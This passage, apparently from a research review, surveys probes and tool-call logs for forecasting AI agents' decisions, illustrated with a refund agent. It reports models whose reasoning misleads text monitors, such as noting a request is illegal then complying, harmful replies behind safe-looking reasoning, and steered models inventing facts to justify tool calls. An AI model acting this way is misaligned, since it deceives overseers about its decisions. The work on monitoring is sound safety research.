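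Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model keeps writing as if undecided after its answer can be read from its internal activity. On one history question, the probe gave answer B a probability of over 90% before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's forecast stayed the same.

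On a question about the programming language Python, by contrast, the probe rose to 90% for an answer that would have been right in Python 2. At step 38, R1 identified the question as being about Python 3, and the text and the probe switched to another answer at about the same time.

The probe's accuracy also depends on the size of the model. In smaller models trained to imitate R1, its average accuracy on MMLU fell from 73% with 32 billion parameters to 55% with 1.5 billion. The smallest model's answer became readable mainly in the second half of its reasoning. Small models may have to reason through questions that R1 can answer from memory.

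#### Visible changes of mind

A text monitor might treat "wait, let me reconsider" as a sign that the decision is still open. To test whether it is, Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark every step where the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. They then selected the 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout.

Moments of visible reconsideration occurred 0.020 times per step in the confident traces and 0.045 times per step in the others. For gpt-oss-120b, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. Reconsideration was thus about twice as common when the network was less settled, but it also appeared when the forecast had been settled all along. These rates support a weaker claim than that of Boppana and colleagues, who write that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large internal shifts.

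A change of mind in the text also does not show when the internal shift happened. On MMLU, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after the probe's top probability moved by 20 points as after other steps. This pattern did not appear on GPQA. For gpt-oss-120b, changes in the text sometimes seemed to come before the internal shift, and the results depended heavily on the size of the window. For the refund agent, repeated second thoughts in the trace would be modest evidence that the decision is still open, but a single "wait" would be an unreliable sign that it is changing.

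#### Using the probe to stop early

These probes produced the token savings mentioned earlier, up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA. When the system stops the reasoning, it returns the probe's prediction as the answer. With a confidence threshold of 95%, R1 kept 97% of its original accuracy on MMLU and generated 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA, it also kept 97% of its accuracy with a threshold of 80%, and generated half as many tokens.

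Stopping the reasoning once the probe's confidence passes a threshold only works if that confidence is well calibrated. The probe for R1 was well calibrated on both MMLU and GPQA. The probe for gpt-oss-120b was well calibrated on MMLU but overconfident on GPQA, so a threshold chosen on familiar tasks could stop the reasoning too soon on new ones.

Forced answering is sometimes more accurate than a probe. Early in R1's MMLU traces, it was right more often when the two disagreed. The probe's advantage is that it needs little extra compute, because it reads activations the network has already produced.

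### Forecasting whether a model will comply

Chan and colleagues forecast whether a model would refuse a harmful request or carry it out, which is closer to an agent's decision. They used five small open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Developers had trained these models further on reasoning examples, which made them less likely to refuse. The requests came from three standard safety tests, and an automatic judge labelled each reply safe or unsafe.

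The model's reasoning was often a poor predictor of its final decision. In one trace, the model noted that the request was illegal and that it should not answer, then gave the instructions anyway. In other traces, it discussed harmful details but ended up refusing.

Refusals were the rarer outcome, so Chan and colleagues scored each monitor by how well it found them. They used the F1 score, which combines precision with recall, the share of real refusals that the monitor catches:

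F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a monitor forecasts 30 refusals, 20 of them correctly, and there were 25 in all, its precision is 0.67, its recall 0.80 and its F1 0.73. These are the scores for s1.1-7B, the model they studied most:

| Forecaster | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Harmfulness classifier reading the reasoning | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
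| GPT-4.1-nano reading the reasoning | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| ModernBERT, trained on the reasoning text | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Guessing at the base rate | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

The probe was trained on labelled examples, while GPT-4.1-nano had only instructions. That difference doesn't explain the whole gap in performance, because ModernBERT, a text classifier trained on the same labels, also did worse than the probe.

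The probe's lead was smaller on other models. On StrongReject, it had the best F1 for all five models, but for R1-Distill-Llama-8B it led by only 0.58 to 0.52. On that model, a harmfulness classifier beat the probe by 0.61 to 0.54 in precision averaged over all possible thresholds. Which forecaster is better there depends on the threshold the shop chooses for its alarm.

#### The comparison with human readers

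To compare against human forecasters, Chan and colleagues cut the test to 60 items. Seven computer science graduate students read each request and the model's reasoning, then forecast whether the reply would be safe. One group first received 100 labelled examples, and the other received only the instructions. The probe and the GPT-4.1 models got the same 100 examples.

The probe had the highest F1, ahead of the GPT-4.1 models and the students. Students averaged 0.52 with the examples and 0.57 without them. They also agreed with one another less when they had the examples, scoring 0.29 compared with 0.50, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

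In interviews, the students said the examples were hard to learn from. Some had picked up on the length of the reasoning or on words such as "illegal", which had no consistent link with the reply. One spent over an hour on the examples without finding a strategy, and another estimated that studying them properly would take at least 12 hours. With three or four people in each group and scores that varied by 0.05 to 0.11 within groups, it is clearer that the examples didn't help than that they made anyone worse.

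The students' accuracy was higher than their F1, at 76% and 78%. However, about 73% of s1.1-7B's replies to StrongReject were unsafe, so if the 60 items had a similar mix, someone who always forecast compliance would have been right almost as often.

#### Fifty sentences ahead

The main scores measure how well a probe predicts the reply the model would give at that point, so the predictions have almost no lead time. Chan and colleagues therefore also tested whether a probe could predict the reply the model would give after more reasoning. For replies 50 sentences later, the probe's F1 was between 0.50 and 0.60 when it was given 30 to 40 sentences of reasoning, but only 0.35 to 0.40 when it was given five or fewer.

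Probes trained to judge the immediate reply did even better at this than probes trained for the specific distance, which suggests that the model's stance usually carried over from one part of the reasoning to the next. When Chan and colleagues measured progress as a share of the trace, F1 rose steadily from about 0.50 before any reasoning to between 0.75 and 0.80 at the end. They conclude that a reliable forecast requires about half the trace.

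An F1 of 0.50 before any reasoning also shows that part of the probe's performance comes from the request alone, just as task difficulty can account for part of the performance in forecasts of success. Chan and colleagues tested the probe on new requests but did not compare repeated runs of the same request, so their scores don't show how well it can tell which runs of a given request will end in refusal.

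#### Newer models and misleading traces

Chrabąszcz and colleagues made a similar comparison, mostly on newer open models. Their probes pooled activations over the prompt and the reasoning and combined several layers. The text monitors were three other language models that read the reasoning. These are the AUROCs for predicting a harmful reply:

| Model | Last-token probe | Max-pooled probe | Best text monitor |
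|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.833 | 0.971 | 0.852 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.914 | 0.958 | 0.878 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.712 | 0.934 | 0.791 |

A probe is most valuable when the reasoning looks safe but the reply is harmful, which happened in 3% to 12% of cases. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the probes caught roughly 40% of these. That is much lower than one might expect from an AUROC above 0.9, but a monitor that relied on the reasoning text would catch none of them.

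Some of the high AUROC probably comes from the request here too. Chrabąszcz and colleagues also trained probes on existing examples of harmful and harmless text, labelled independently of the model's replies. For the five Llama and Qwen models, these probes came within 0.03 AUROC of probes trained on the model's replies. They seem to detect harmful content in general, which often coincides with a harmful reply but isn't the same as a decision to comply. For the two Gemma models, training on the model's replies raised the AUROC by 0.10 to 0.12, so those probes did detect something about the model's own behaviour.

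### Predicting the answer and predicting whether it is right

Many probes that researchers say forecast a model's outcome predict only whether its answer will be correct. At the shop, such a probe might predict that the agent is about to break the refund policy, but not whether it will wrongly deny a refund or wrongly grant one.

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) trained probes for the option a model would choose and probes for the correct option, using the same multiple-choice questions. Just before the model answered, the probes for its choice had an AUROC of at least 0.995 on every question set, while those for the correct option ranged from 0.855 to 0.992. The models answered without reasoning first, so the forecasts of their choices came about one token before the answer.

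In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) used activations from before the first word of the solution to predict whether two small models would solve maths problems. On test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, accuracy ranged from 60% to 76.4%. A text classifier given only the problem scored between 53.5% and 69.1%, so the activations added some predictive information, but much of the forecast could be made from the question alone.

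More reasoning didn't always improve accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on one set of algebra problems rose from 60% before the solution to 69.4% at its end, but on olympiad problems it fell slightly, from 76.4% to 75.9%.

In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) tested Qwen3-8B on 750 easy and 750 hard maths problems, an experiment that Bulut later rebuilt with repeated attempts. The model solved 85% of the easy problems and 32% of the hard ones, so a forecaster that could only tell the two groups apart would do well. After four tokens, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 overall, but 0.77 within the easy group and 0.72 within the hard group.

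David reads the result as early self-assessment by the model, but Bulut's near-chance scores within problems suggest that the probe mainly detected hard problems. David, like Afzal and colleagues, stopped the models at 512 tokens, so their probes may partly have predicted which problems would reach that limit before the model finished.

Correctness is usually harder to forecast. Chrabąszcz and colleagues' simple max-pooled probes scored only 0.66 to 0.76 on one set of maths problems. Forecasts of mistakes in maths were nearly as good after 5% of the reasoning as at the end, while forecasts of harmful replies kept improving as the model wrote more.

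### Access, new tasks and new models

If the shop rents its model and gets back only text, only the company that runs the model can probe it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that helped Google detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes classify the user's input and don't forecast the model's action, but they show what running a probe costs. They performed about as well as language models that read the same text, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A system that used the probes and passed only the 8% of cases where they were uncertain to a language model made fewer errors than either method alone.

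Probes that average their scores over all tokens did poorly on long inputs. Suppose 20 tokens about declining a refund each score 6, and every other token scores −1. In a run of 100 tokens the average is 0.4, which points to a denial. In a run of 4,000 tokens it is −0.97, although the agent has written the same thing about the refund. Attention probes had the opposite problem, raising too many false alarms on long inputs. Kramár and colleagues got better results by keeping only the highest-scoring token for each of several sets of weights. Probes on agents that read web pages and long order histories would often face long inputs like these.

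#### Moving a probe to another task

Probes usually keep part of their accuracy on a new task. Boppana and colleagues' MMLU probe for R1 was right 68% of the time on GPQA, and extra training on 19 GPQA questions made no difference. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes that separated successful from failed reasoning beat chance in 587 of 600 transfers from one task to another. But their average AUROC was only 0.62 to 0.65 when the two tasks were of different types, and 0.67 to 0.71 when they were of the same type.

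Transfer can also work in only one direction. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) trained probes to predict a model's verdict on its own answers. A probe trained on a language-inference task scored 0.934 on trivia questions, close to the 0.986 scored by a probe trained on trivia. The trivia probe scored 0.587 on language inference, compared with 0.868 for the probe trained on that task.

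A transferred probe can even rank cases backwards. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues applied a harmfulness probe for Gemma 4 12B to another collection of requests, its AUROC fell from 0.862 to 0.307. They then kept the probe and used labelled examples from the new collection to train a second classifier on how the probe's score changed during the run, such as its trend and where it settled. This raised the AUROC to 0.933. The shop would still need some labelled cases whenever it put the agent to a new use.

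#### Moving a probe to another model

Two networks may store the same information in different places, so a probe trained on one may not work on the other. Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose layers are the same size, and the forecasts were no better than chance.

Their solution describes each case by its similarity to a fixed set of examples called anchors. The shop could choose 300 old refund requests and run them through both models. For a new request with activations u, it would compute the angle to the activations v of each anchor,

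angle = arccos(u·v / (|u| |v|)),

and train the probe on the 300 angles. Both models then produce lists of the same length with the same meaning, and the second model needs no labelled cases.

A transferred probe scored 0.780 at predicting whether a maths solution would be correct, against 0.818 for one trained directly on the model being tested. Chance is 0.5, so the transferred probe kept 88% (0.280/0.318) of the score above chance. Averages for the other kinds of task ranged from 85% to 99%. But on gpt-oss-20b, the transferred maths probe scored 0.524. A probe trained directly on that model reached about 0.785, so the model's activity did contain the information that the transferred probe missed. The shop would need some labelled runs from the new model to discover such a failure.

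Even an update to the same model can make a probe unreliable. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained safety probes on two open models, changed the models in routine ways and retested the probes. Compressing the models' numbers to save memory lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of tests. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method.

The damage also depended on what the probe detected. Across all updates, probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 in 57% of tests, while probes for distinguishing unsafe requests from harmless lookalikes lost that much in 8%. The information usually survived in a changed form. In a follow-up test, Duan realigned the new activations without new labels, which repaired all 111 cases that needed it.

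## Whether a choice that can be read early has already been made

If a probe forecasts a denial before the refund agent has written any reasoning, the agent may have already decided, and its reasoning may only justify the decision. Esakkiraja and colleagues argue for a version of this explanation in models that choose whether to call a tool. Other researchers using similar probes have found almost no sign of the decision until the reasoning is nearly over.

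### Readable, predictive and causal

Information is readable if a probe can recover it from a model's activations, predictive if it helps forecast the final action, and causal if changing it changes the action. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to refund a kettle, and a probe can recover the delivery date. If the agent denies most late requests, the date is also predictive. But the agent may deny them because of the number of earlier refunds, which tends to be higher for customers who ask late. Editing the model's representation of the date would then leave the decision unchanged.

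Models don't always act on information that a probe can read. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) labelled a tool necessary for a task if the model failed the task without it. Probes on six models predicted this label with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96 just before the models began to answer. The models still called tools they did not need. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks.

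A predictive signal may also have no causal role. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a probe to classify finished maths solutions as right or wrong, and it reached an AUROC of 0.95 on new problems. When they subtracted the probe's direction from the activations while the model worked, accuracy rose by at most four percentage points. Blending in activations from a correct solution cut one model's accuracy from 65% to zero. That edit was crude and may have broken the model, so its failure is weak evidence about what the signal normally does.

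A shop that only wants to hold doubtful refunds for review can use any signal that predicts the agent's decision, whether or not the signal affects that decision. But even a signal that does affect the decision doesn't show that the agent has already made it. A first impression against the customer may influence the outcome and still be outweighed by a good explanation of the fault. The agent has decided only once it has passed the commitment point, after which its choice no longer changes.

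### Reading a tool call before the reasoning starts

Esakkiraja and colleagues tested two small open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks. In the first, When2Call, each example has a user's request and a list of tools, which may be empty. The right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or say that no listed tool can help. The second, built from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), mixes requests that a listed tool can handle with requests that no listed tool can handle. The researchers recorded whether the model called a tool, then trained linear probes to predict this from single positions before, during and after the reasoning.

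Before the first word of reasoning, the best layer's AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. It dropped early, about 5% of the way through the reasoning, then recovered to nearly 1 by the end. Forecasts made before the reasoning matched those made at its end in more than 80% of cases. In the rest, either the reasoning changed the outcome or one of the forecasts was wrong.

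The researchers suggest that the dip reflects uncertainty introduced by the reasoning, but it could also come from where the network stores the information. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found a similar dip when they measured how clearly refusals separate from compliance along the reasoning of four open models. They also probed the prompt, where the signal was weak over most positions and rose sharply in the last few, just before the model starts writing. A probe that reads one position may do well at the end of the prompt and badly in the middle of a sentence, even if the model's leaning has not changed.

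### Pushing the model towards a tool call

To test whether the early signal was causal, Esakkiraja and colleagues used steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the activations and checking whether the behaviour changes. They averaged the activations just before the reasoning over cases where the model called a tool (μ₊) and over cases where it did not (μ₋), and took the difference:

v = μ₊ − μ₋.

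They then replaced the activations h at one layer with

h′ = h + αv,

where a positive α pushes towards a call and a negative α pushes away from one. In a toy network with two activations, tool calls might average (2, 1) and other cases (1, 3), so v is (1, −2). With α = 1, the push moves a typical no-call case from (1, 3) to (2, 1), the average for tool calls. With α = 12, it moves the case to (13, −21), far from either average.

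The strongest pushes used α = 12, or 30 for GLM on BFCL, where activations were much larger. They flipped these shares of 100 held-out cases in each direction:

| Model | Benchmark | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The control experiment used a steering vector of similar size from an unrelated task, separating true from false statements. This vector flipped no actions, so the earlier flips were not just damage from a large change to the model's activations.

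The cases that flipped were probably the closer decisions. In all eight comparisons, the unsteered model had on average reasoned longer about the cases that later flipped than about those that did not. For Qwen's induced calls on When2Call, the averages were 420 and 158 tokens.

The experiment is an incomplete test of whether the model decides early, because the researchers took the vector from activations before the reasoning but added it throughout the run, including at the tokens that opened the tool call. The vector may have changed an early decision, influenced each sentence of the reasoning, or made a call more likely at the last moment. Qwen's choices also flipped more often when it reasoned than when it answered directly. For induced calls on When2Call, the rates were 62% and 29%. If the model had fixed its choice before reasoning, the reasoning should have made little difference.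 However, the researchers also added the vector more times in longer runs, which could explain the higher rate.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, steered five older models in a similar way. They acknowledge the same ambiguity and suggest stopping the steering before the model states its answer. Steering along random directions of the same size also flipped many answers, levelling off at around half, as guessing on a yes-or-no question would, but the probe's direction flipped more. They then steered a reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b. On one task, a probe predicted its answers in advance with an AUROC above 0.9, but steering hardly changed them.

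#### Reasons for the flipped choice

When steering flipped a choice, the model often wrote reasons for the new one. In one of Esakkiraja and colleagues' examples, a user says "play baby Shark" and the only tool available changes the volume. Without steering, Qwen replied that it could not play songs. When steered towards a tool call, it still wrote that the tool did not match the request, but then gave reasons for setting the volume to 100 and did so.

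Two other language models compared the steered responses with the originals and sorted the changes into six categories. They agreed on the category for 58 of the calls that steering induced in Qwen on When2Call. In 53 of these, Qwen had invented facts, default values or user intentions to support the call. In the other five, it had mentioned a constraint and then dismissed it. When steering suppressed a call, the reasoning usually became longer and more hesitant. For example, when a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the steered model went back and forth over whether it needed to include a state with the city, and then abandoned the search. The two models' instructions identified which response was steered, so their labels were not blind.

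A model can evidently write an argument for a choice it was steered into. This does not establish that its ordinary reasoning works the same way, because the steering also acted on the reasoning as the model wrote it. Cox and colleagues found signs that steering affected answers in two ways. Sometimes a steered model invented a premise, such as Lionel Messi being a basketball player, and argued from it. At other times it stated correct premises and then gave the opposite of the answer they supported, so the steering apparently changed the answer without acting through the stated reasons.

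### What the prompt gives away

A simpler explanation for the early forecasts is that the probes detect information in the prompt. A model can't call a tool when the tool list is empty, and it usually declines when no tool fits the request. A probe that detected only whether the list contained a suitable tool could therefore predict many of the actions. If the shop trained a probe on requests where the agent sometimes had a refund tool and sometimes didn't, the probe could score well without learning how the agent weighs a late fault.

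Esakkiraja and colleagues don't report a prompt-only baseline, such as a classifier given only the request and the tool list. If this classifier matched the probe, the activations would have added nothing to the prediction. If it did much worse, the activations would contain information that is not obvious from the prompt, although a stronger prompt-only classifier might still match the probe. Neither result would settle whether the model had already decided. An easy choice can be obvious from the prompt, and the model may also make it as soon as it has read the prompt.

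Before the agent writes its first word, a probe can read only information that comes from the prompt, so its forecast is practically the same for every run of the same request. If 62 of 100 runs end in a denial, the best possible forecast is a 0.62 probability of denial, and the 38 refunds show that the decision was still open. If all 100 end in a denial, the agent may have decided at once, or it may have needed the reasoning and reached the same conclusion every time, just as someone who carefully multiplies 19 by 23 always gets 437 without having known the answer in advance.

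Matched prompts can at least rule out the tool list as the explanation. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of programming requests with the same task and tool, changing only one verb, for example from "write" to "discuss". They kept only pairs in which the change turned Qwen3-8B's tool call into a text reply. They then applied a steering vector only at the last position before the reply, with α = 1. Adding the vector turned every text reply in the test pairs into a call, and subtracting it stopped every call.

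In long customer-service conversations from τ²-bench, the same vector induced tool calls at 70% of the points where the model would have written text, and suppressed 37% of the calls it would have made. A random vector of the same size changed at most 1.5%. These results are better evidence of a causal signal than the effect of a push twelve times as large at every token. But Qwen wrote no reasoning in these tests, so the signal came only one token before the call. It remains unknown whether the choice would have survived reasoning.

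Ri and colleagues tested how well early signals predict whether a model will refuse a request after reasoning. Probes at the first token of reasoning predicted refusals in four models with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.95. Their text control used only the first word the model generated, so it doesn't show how well the request alone predicts refusal. They also cut each trace after 20% of the reasoning and sampled eight final responses from that point. The eight usually agreed on whether to refuse, which suggests that the outcome settles early in the reasoning, but not necessarily before it starts. Turning reasoning on changed the majority decision for 3% to 30% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of request.

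### Reading the next word instead of the decision

A probe trained to detect the final decision may instead detect whatever the model is about to write. Suppose the refund agent, while weighing its options, is about to write "I could deny this". The network must already represent the word "deny" in some form to produce it. A probe that detects this representation will forecast a denial, even if the agent goes on to grant the refund.

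Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the two signals using artificial puzzles in which a model works through rules to choose among several named candidates. In each correct solution, they looked for a wrong candidate that the model named before it first named the right one. At the token just before that name, they trained two probes of the same design, one for the candidate about to appear and one for the final answer. These are the shares of correct forecasts, with chance in brackets:

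| Model | Next candidate named | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) |

Chance is higher for the next candidate because that candidate is always a wrong one, which leaves one fewer to guess from. To compare the two probes fairly, the researchers subtracted chance from each:

gap = (0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) ≈ 0.70.

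The final answer became readable only when Qwen was about to write it. The probe's accuracy was 18%, about chance, sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion. It rose to 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before.

To test whether the probe scored low on the final answer because it was insensitive, Han and colleagues added an artificial answer signal to Qwen's activations. At a tenth of its full strength, the signal raised the probe's accuracy to 0.317, so the probe should have detected a natural signal of the same kind and strength. It could still have missed an answer stored in another form.

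In an exploratory test, the researchers replaced the activations just before one candidate's name with those from just before another's. Qwen then named the other candidate 70% of the time, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random position. Its final answer changed in 0.5% of these runs, compared with 0.3% with no replacement. The activations strongly affected which candidate Qwen named next but had little visible effect on its decision.

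#### A case where the final answer dominates

Han and colleagues also found a setting that reverses the order. They had Qwen3-8B reason through multiple-choice questions from MMLU and used attention probes that took the whole prefix as input instead of a single position. They tested the probes at points where the next option letter in the reasoning differed from the model's final answer. At one layer, the final-answer probe beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, compared with 23 for the next-letter probe over its own baseline.

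The probe predicted the model's final answer at 40 points above baseline even before the model had mentioned any letter. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12%, so it was tracking the model's choice rather than the correct answer.

The researchers cannot say what reversed the order, because the model, the task, the positions and the type of probe all changed together. They tried to run two models on both tasks with one procedure, but the next-candidate probes did not train reliably on the puzzles, which left no valid comparison. In an exploratory run of Qwen3.5-4B, the model from the puzzles, on the MMLU questions, the final answer was also the more readable target, by about the same margin as for Qwen3-8B. A difference between models is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

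### A decision that appears late

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied whether an assistant following a group conversation should speak up or stay silent. About 13% of the moments in their data call for speaking, for example to correct a factual error. They trained linear probes on Qwen3-8B's activations to predict its decision. Before the reasoning began, the probes had an AUROC of 0.664. A classifier that saw only the words of the conversation scored 0.631, so the activations added very little. The probes still scored only 0.64 to 0.68 at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the reasoning, then reached 0.976 at the end.

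The researchers also trained a version of the model to give its decision directly, without reasoning. A probe at the same position before the reply predicted that model's decision with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text-only classifier. A probe at that position can therefore detect a decision made while the model reads the prompt, so the reasoning model's low early scores did not result from probing the wrong position.

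Mendi and Bent also controlled for a problem that may affect the tool-calling benchmarks. In their full data, moments for speaking and moments for silence often came from different kinds of conversation, so a probe could score well just by distinguishing the kinds. To prevent this, they compared only similar conversations. Their main test used short excerpts, but on complete conversations, activations from before the reasoning did improve somewhat on the text baseline, though the decision was still much easier to read at the end.

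The jump at the end may partly reflect text the model had already written. If the last sentence of the reasoning says that the assistant should stay silent, a probe can detect the decision from that sentence, or from the answer the model is about to give. The flat scores before the jump could also come from reading single positions, a limitation Boppana and colleagues also found with their linear probes.

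Mendi and Bent therefore tested directly whether the reasoning influenced the decision. Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of decisions, and replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Disrupting the format alone clearly changes some decisions, since this model speaks at almost every opportunity when it has no reasoning. The difference of 12.6 percentage points suggests that the content of the first half also had a modest influence.

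### What could explain the conflict

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Choice | What the probe reads | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esakkiraja and colleagues | Call a tool or not | Last position before the reasoning | AUROC above 0.90; no text baseline |
| Mendi and Bent | Speak or stay silent | Last position before the reasoning | AUROC 0.664; text baseline 0.631 |
| Han and colleagues, puzzles | One of several candidates | Position before a wrong candidate's name | Final answer near chance |
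| Han and colleagues, MMLU | One of four letters | Everything written so far | Final answer well above baseline |

The type and position of the probe cannot explain the sharpest disagreement, because Esakkiraja and colleagues, like Mendi and Bent, used linear probes at the last position before the reasoning. Both groups also tested small Qwen3 models, so the task and the controls are more likely causes. It is often obvious on a first reading whether a listed tool fits a request, while judging whether a remark would help a conversation may take more thought. The scores above 0.90 might also fall if the test compared only requests with similar tool lists.

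Cox and colleagues compared tasks using the same model and method, and found that the final answer was easier to predict in advance when the model had less need to reason. For Gemma 2 9B, reasoning raised accuracy on logic puzzles from 65% to 90%, and probes applied before the reasoning predicted the answer with an AUROC of 0.88. On spotting anachronisms, reasoning raised accuracy by less than half a percentage point, and the probes' AUROC was 0.999.

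The type of probe and the position where it is applied may matter more during the reasoning. Just before the agent writes a candidate's name, that name can dominate the activations. An attention probe can also use earlier positions, where the network may have stored a leaning towards the final answer.

To separate these causes, the shop could test one model on two sets of refund requests. The policy would clearly settle the requests in the first set, while those in the second would require weighing the fault, the dates and the customer's history. The shop would run each request 100 times and record the activations at the same positions in both sets. At each position, it would train single-position and attention probes to predict the next option mentioned and the final action, and compare them with a classifier given only the text. If both probes could read the final action early in the easy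 set but not in the hard one, the task would be the likely cause. If only the attention probe could read it early, and did so in both sets, the cause would be the type of probe.

Finding out whether the agent had already decided takes an intervention as well. Han and colleagues call for one that first passes a check on a case where it should work, because their own attempt at steering failed such a check. The shop could push the agent towards denial only at the last position before the reasoning, then let it write freely. Suppose a request that normally ends in a refund now ends in a denial. Two further tests would show how the push worked:

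| Test | Push before the reasoning | Reasoning the agent must use | What a denial would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed reasoning | No | Written by the pushed agent | The push worked by changing the reasoning |
| Original reasoning | Yes | Written by the undisturbed agent | The early state affected the action without going through the text |

In both tests, the shop would cut the reasoning just before the agent states its decision, so that the agent could not copy the stated decision. It would also repeat the tests that use a push, replacing the vector with a random one of the same size, to measure how many decisions change from the disruption alone.

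## Forecasting from searches and tool calls

An agent's searches and tool calls show what information it has gathered and what it has left unread. A monitor can use this record even when the provider hides the agent's reasoning. Psychologists have long used similar records to study how people choose, and their results suggest what to look for in agents.

### What people look up before they choose

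In a Mouselab experiment, a computer hides the facts about each option in a grid of boxes, and the participant opens the boxes with a mouse. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1988), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, used this method to study choices between gambles. Each move from one box to the next can stay with the same option or go to the same fact about another option. The direction of search is summarised as

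index = (same-option moves − same-fact moves) / (same-option moves + same-fact moves).

Suppose someone buying a kettle moves eight times between the prices of different kettles and twice between facts about one kettle. The index is (2 − 8)/10 = −0.6, which suggests that price will weigh heavily in the purchase. Under time pressure, participants opened boxes faster, focused on the most important facts and shifted towards comparing options one fact at a time.

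Eye-tracking gives a similar record without the boxes. In *Gaze Bias Both Reflects and Influences Preference*, Shimojo, Simion and colleagues (2003) asked people which of two faces was more attractive. At first people looked at both faces equally. Just before they answered, the chance that they were looking at the face they would choose rose to 83% when the faces were closely matched. In another experiment, the researchers repeatedly made people look at one face for 900 milliseconds and the other for 300. People then preferred the longer-shown face about 59% of the time, so looking partly influences the choice as well as reflecting it.

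Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010), in *Visual Fixations and the Computation and Comparison of Value in Simple Choice*, fitted a model of this influence to 39 people choosing between pairs of snacks. In the model, a running total drifts towards one snack or the other until it reaches a threshold. Its average speed towards the left snack is

- d(L − θR) while the person looks left,
- d(θL − R) while the person looks right,

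where L and R are the person's ratings of the snacks and d sets the overall speed. The best value of θ was 0.3, so the snack a person is not looking at counts for only 30% of its value. Suppose the left snack rates 4 and the right one 5. Looking left moves the total by 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 units towards the left snack, and looking right moves it by 5 − 1.2 = 3.8 units towards the right one. The person will usually choose the worse snack if they look at it for more than about 60% of the time.

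These forecasts have a lead time of a second or so. Kasumba, Barbour and Ho (2026), in *Early Prediction of Future Behavioral Strategy from Process Traces*, tried to forecast much further ahead, with records of people playing the cleaning game PowerWash Simulator. They used the order in which players cleaned things on two early levels to predict how the same players would work through a later one. Some players finish one area before moving on, and others hop between areas.

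After 60 minutes of play on the early levels, the forecasts were right 65.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Forecasts from totals, such as the share of a level completed, were right 53.0% of the time. The order of people's actions therefore contained information missing from their results. Kasumba and colleagues left out the 30% of players whose style was in between, which made the task easier. They also predicted a way of working, which is less specific than a choice between options.

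#### Models on a fact-uncovering task

In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) gave eight models, all now old, a Mouselab-style task. Each game has several baskets containing unknown numbers of different kinds of prizes, and the player can spend points to reveal a number before picking a basket. A basket is worth the total points of its prizes, and prizes of the same kind are worth the same number of points.

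In one game, the prizes are worth 1, 3, 8, 17 and 1 points. If a player uncovers only the 17-point row and finds seven of that prize in the second basket and fewer in the others, the player will probably pick the second basket. An observer who sees only the uncovered boxes can forecast this choice.

The forecast works only if the player searches. GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always picked a basket without uncovering any boxes. GPT-4o Mini paid to uncover many boxes, often in multiples of five, as if it were opening whole rows or columns. The other models searched more like people, and three of them became even more humanlike after seeing examples of human games.

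In some games, the player could accept a basket marked as the default. Four models each averaged exactly 179.54 points in these games, as they would if they all accepted the default every time. In such games, the default label forecasts the model's choice better than its searches do, because the model may not search at all.

### What a search or call can reveal

An agent's log has no gaze times, but it contains the words of each query, the order of the calls and the documents the agent opened. In the refund run, these might carry the following information:

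| Feature | Example | Possible meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The agent searches for "repeat refund claims", not "kettle fault" | It is considering a reason to deny |
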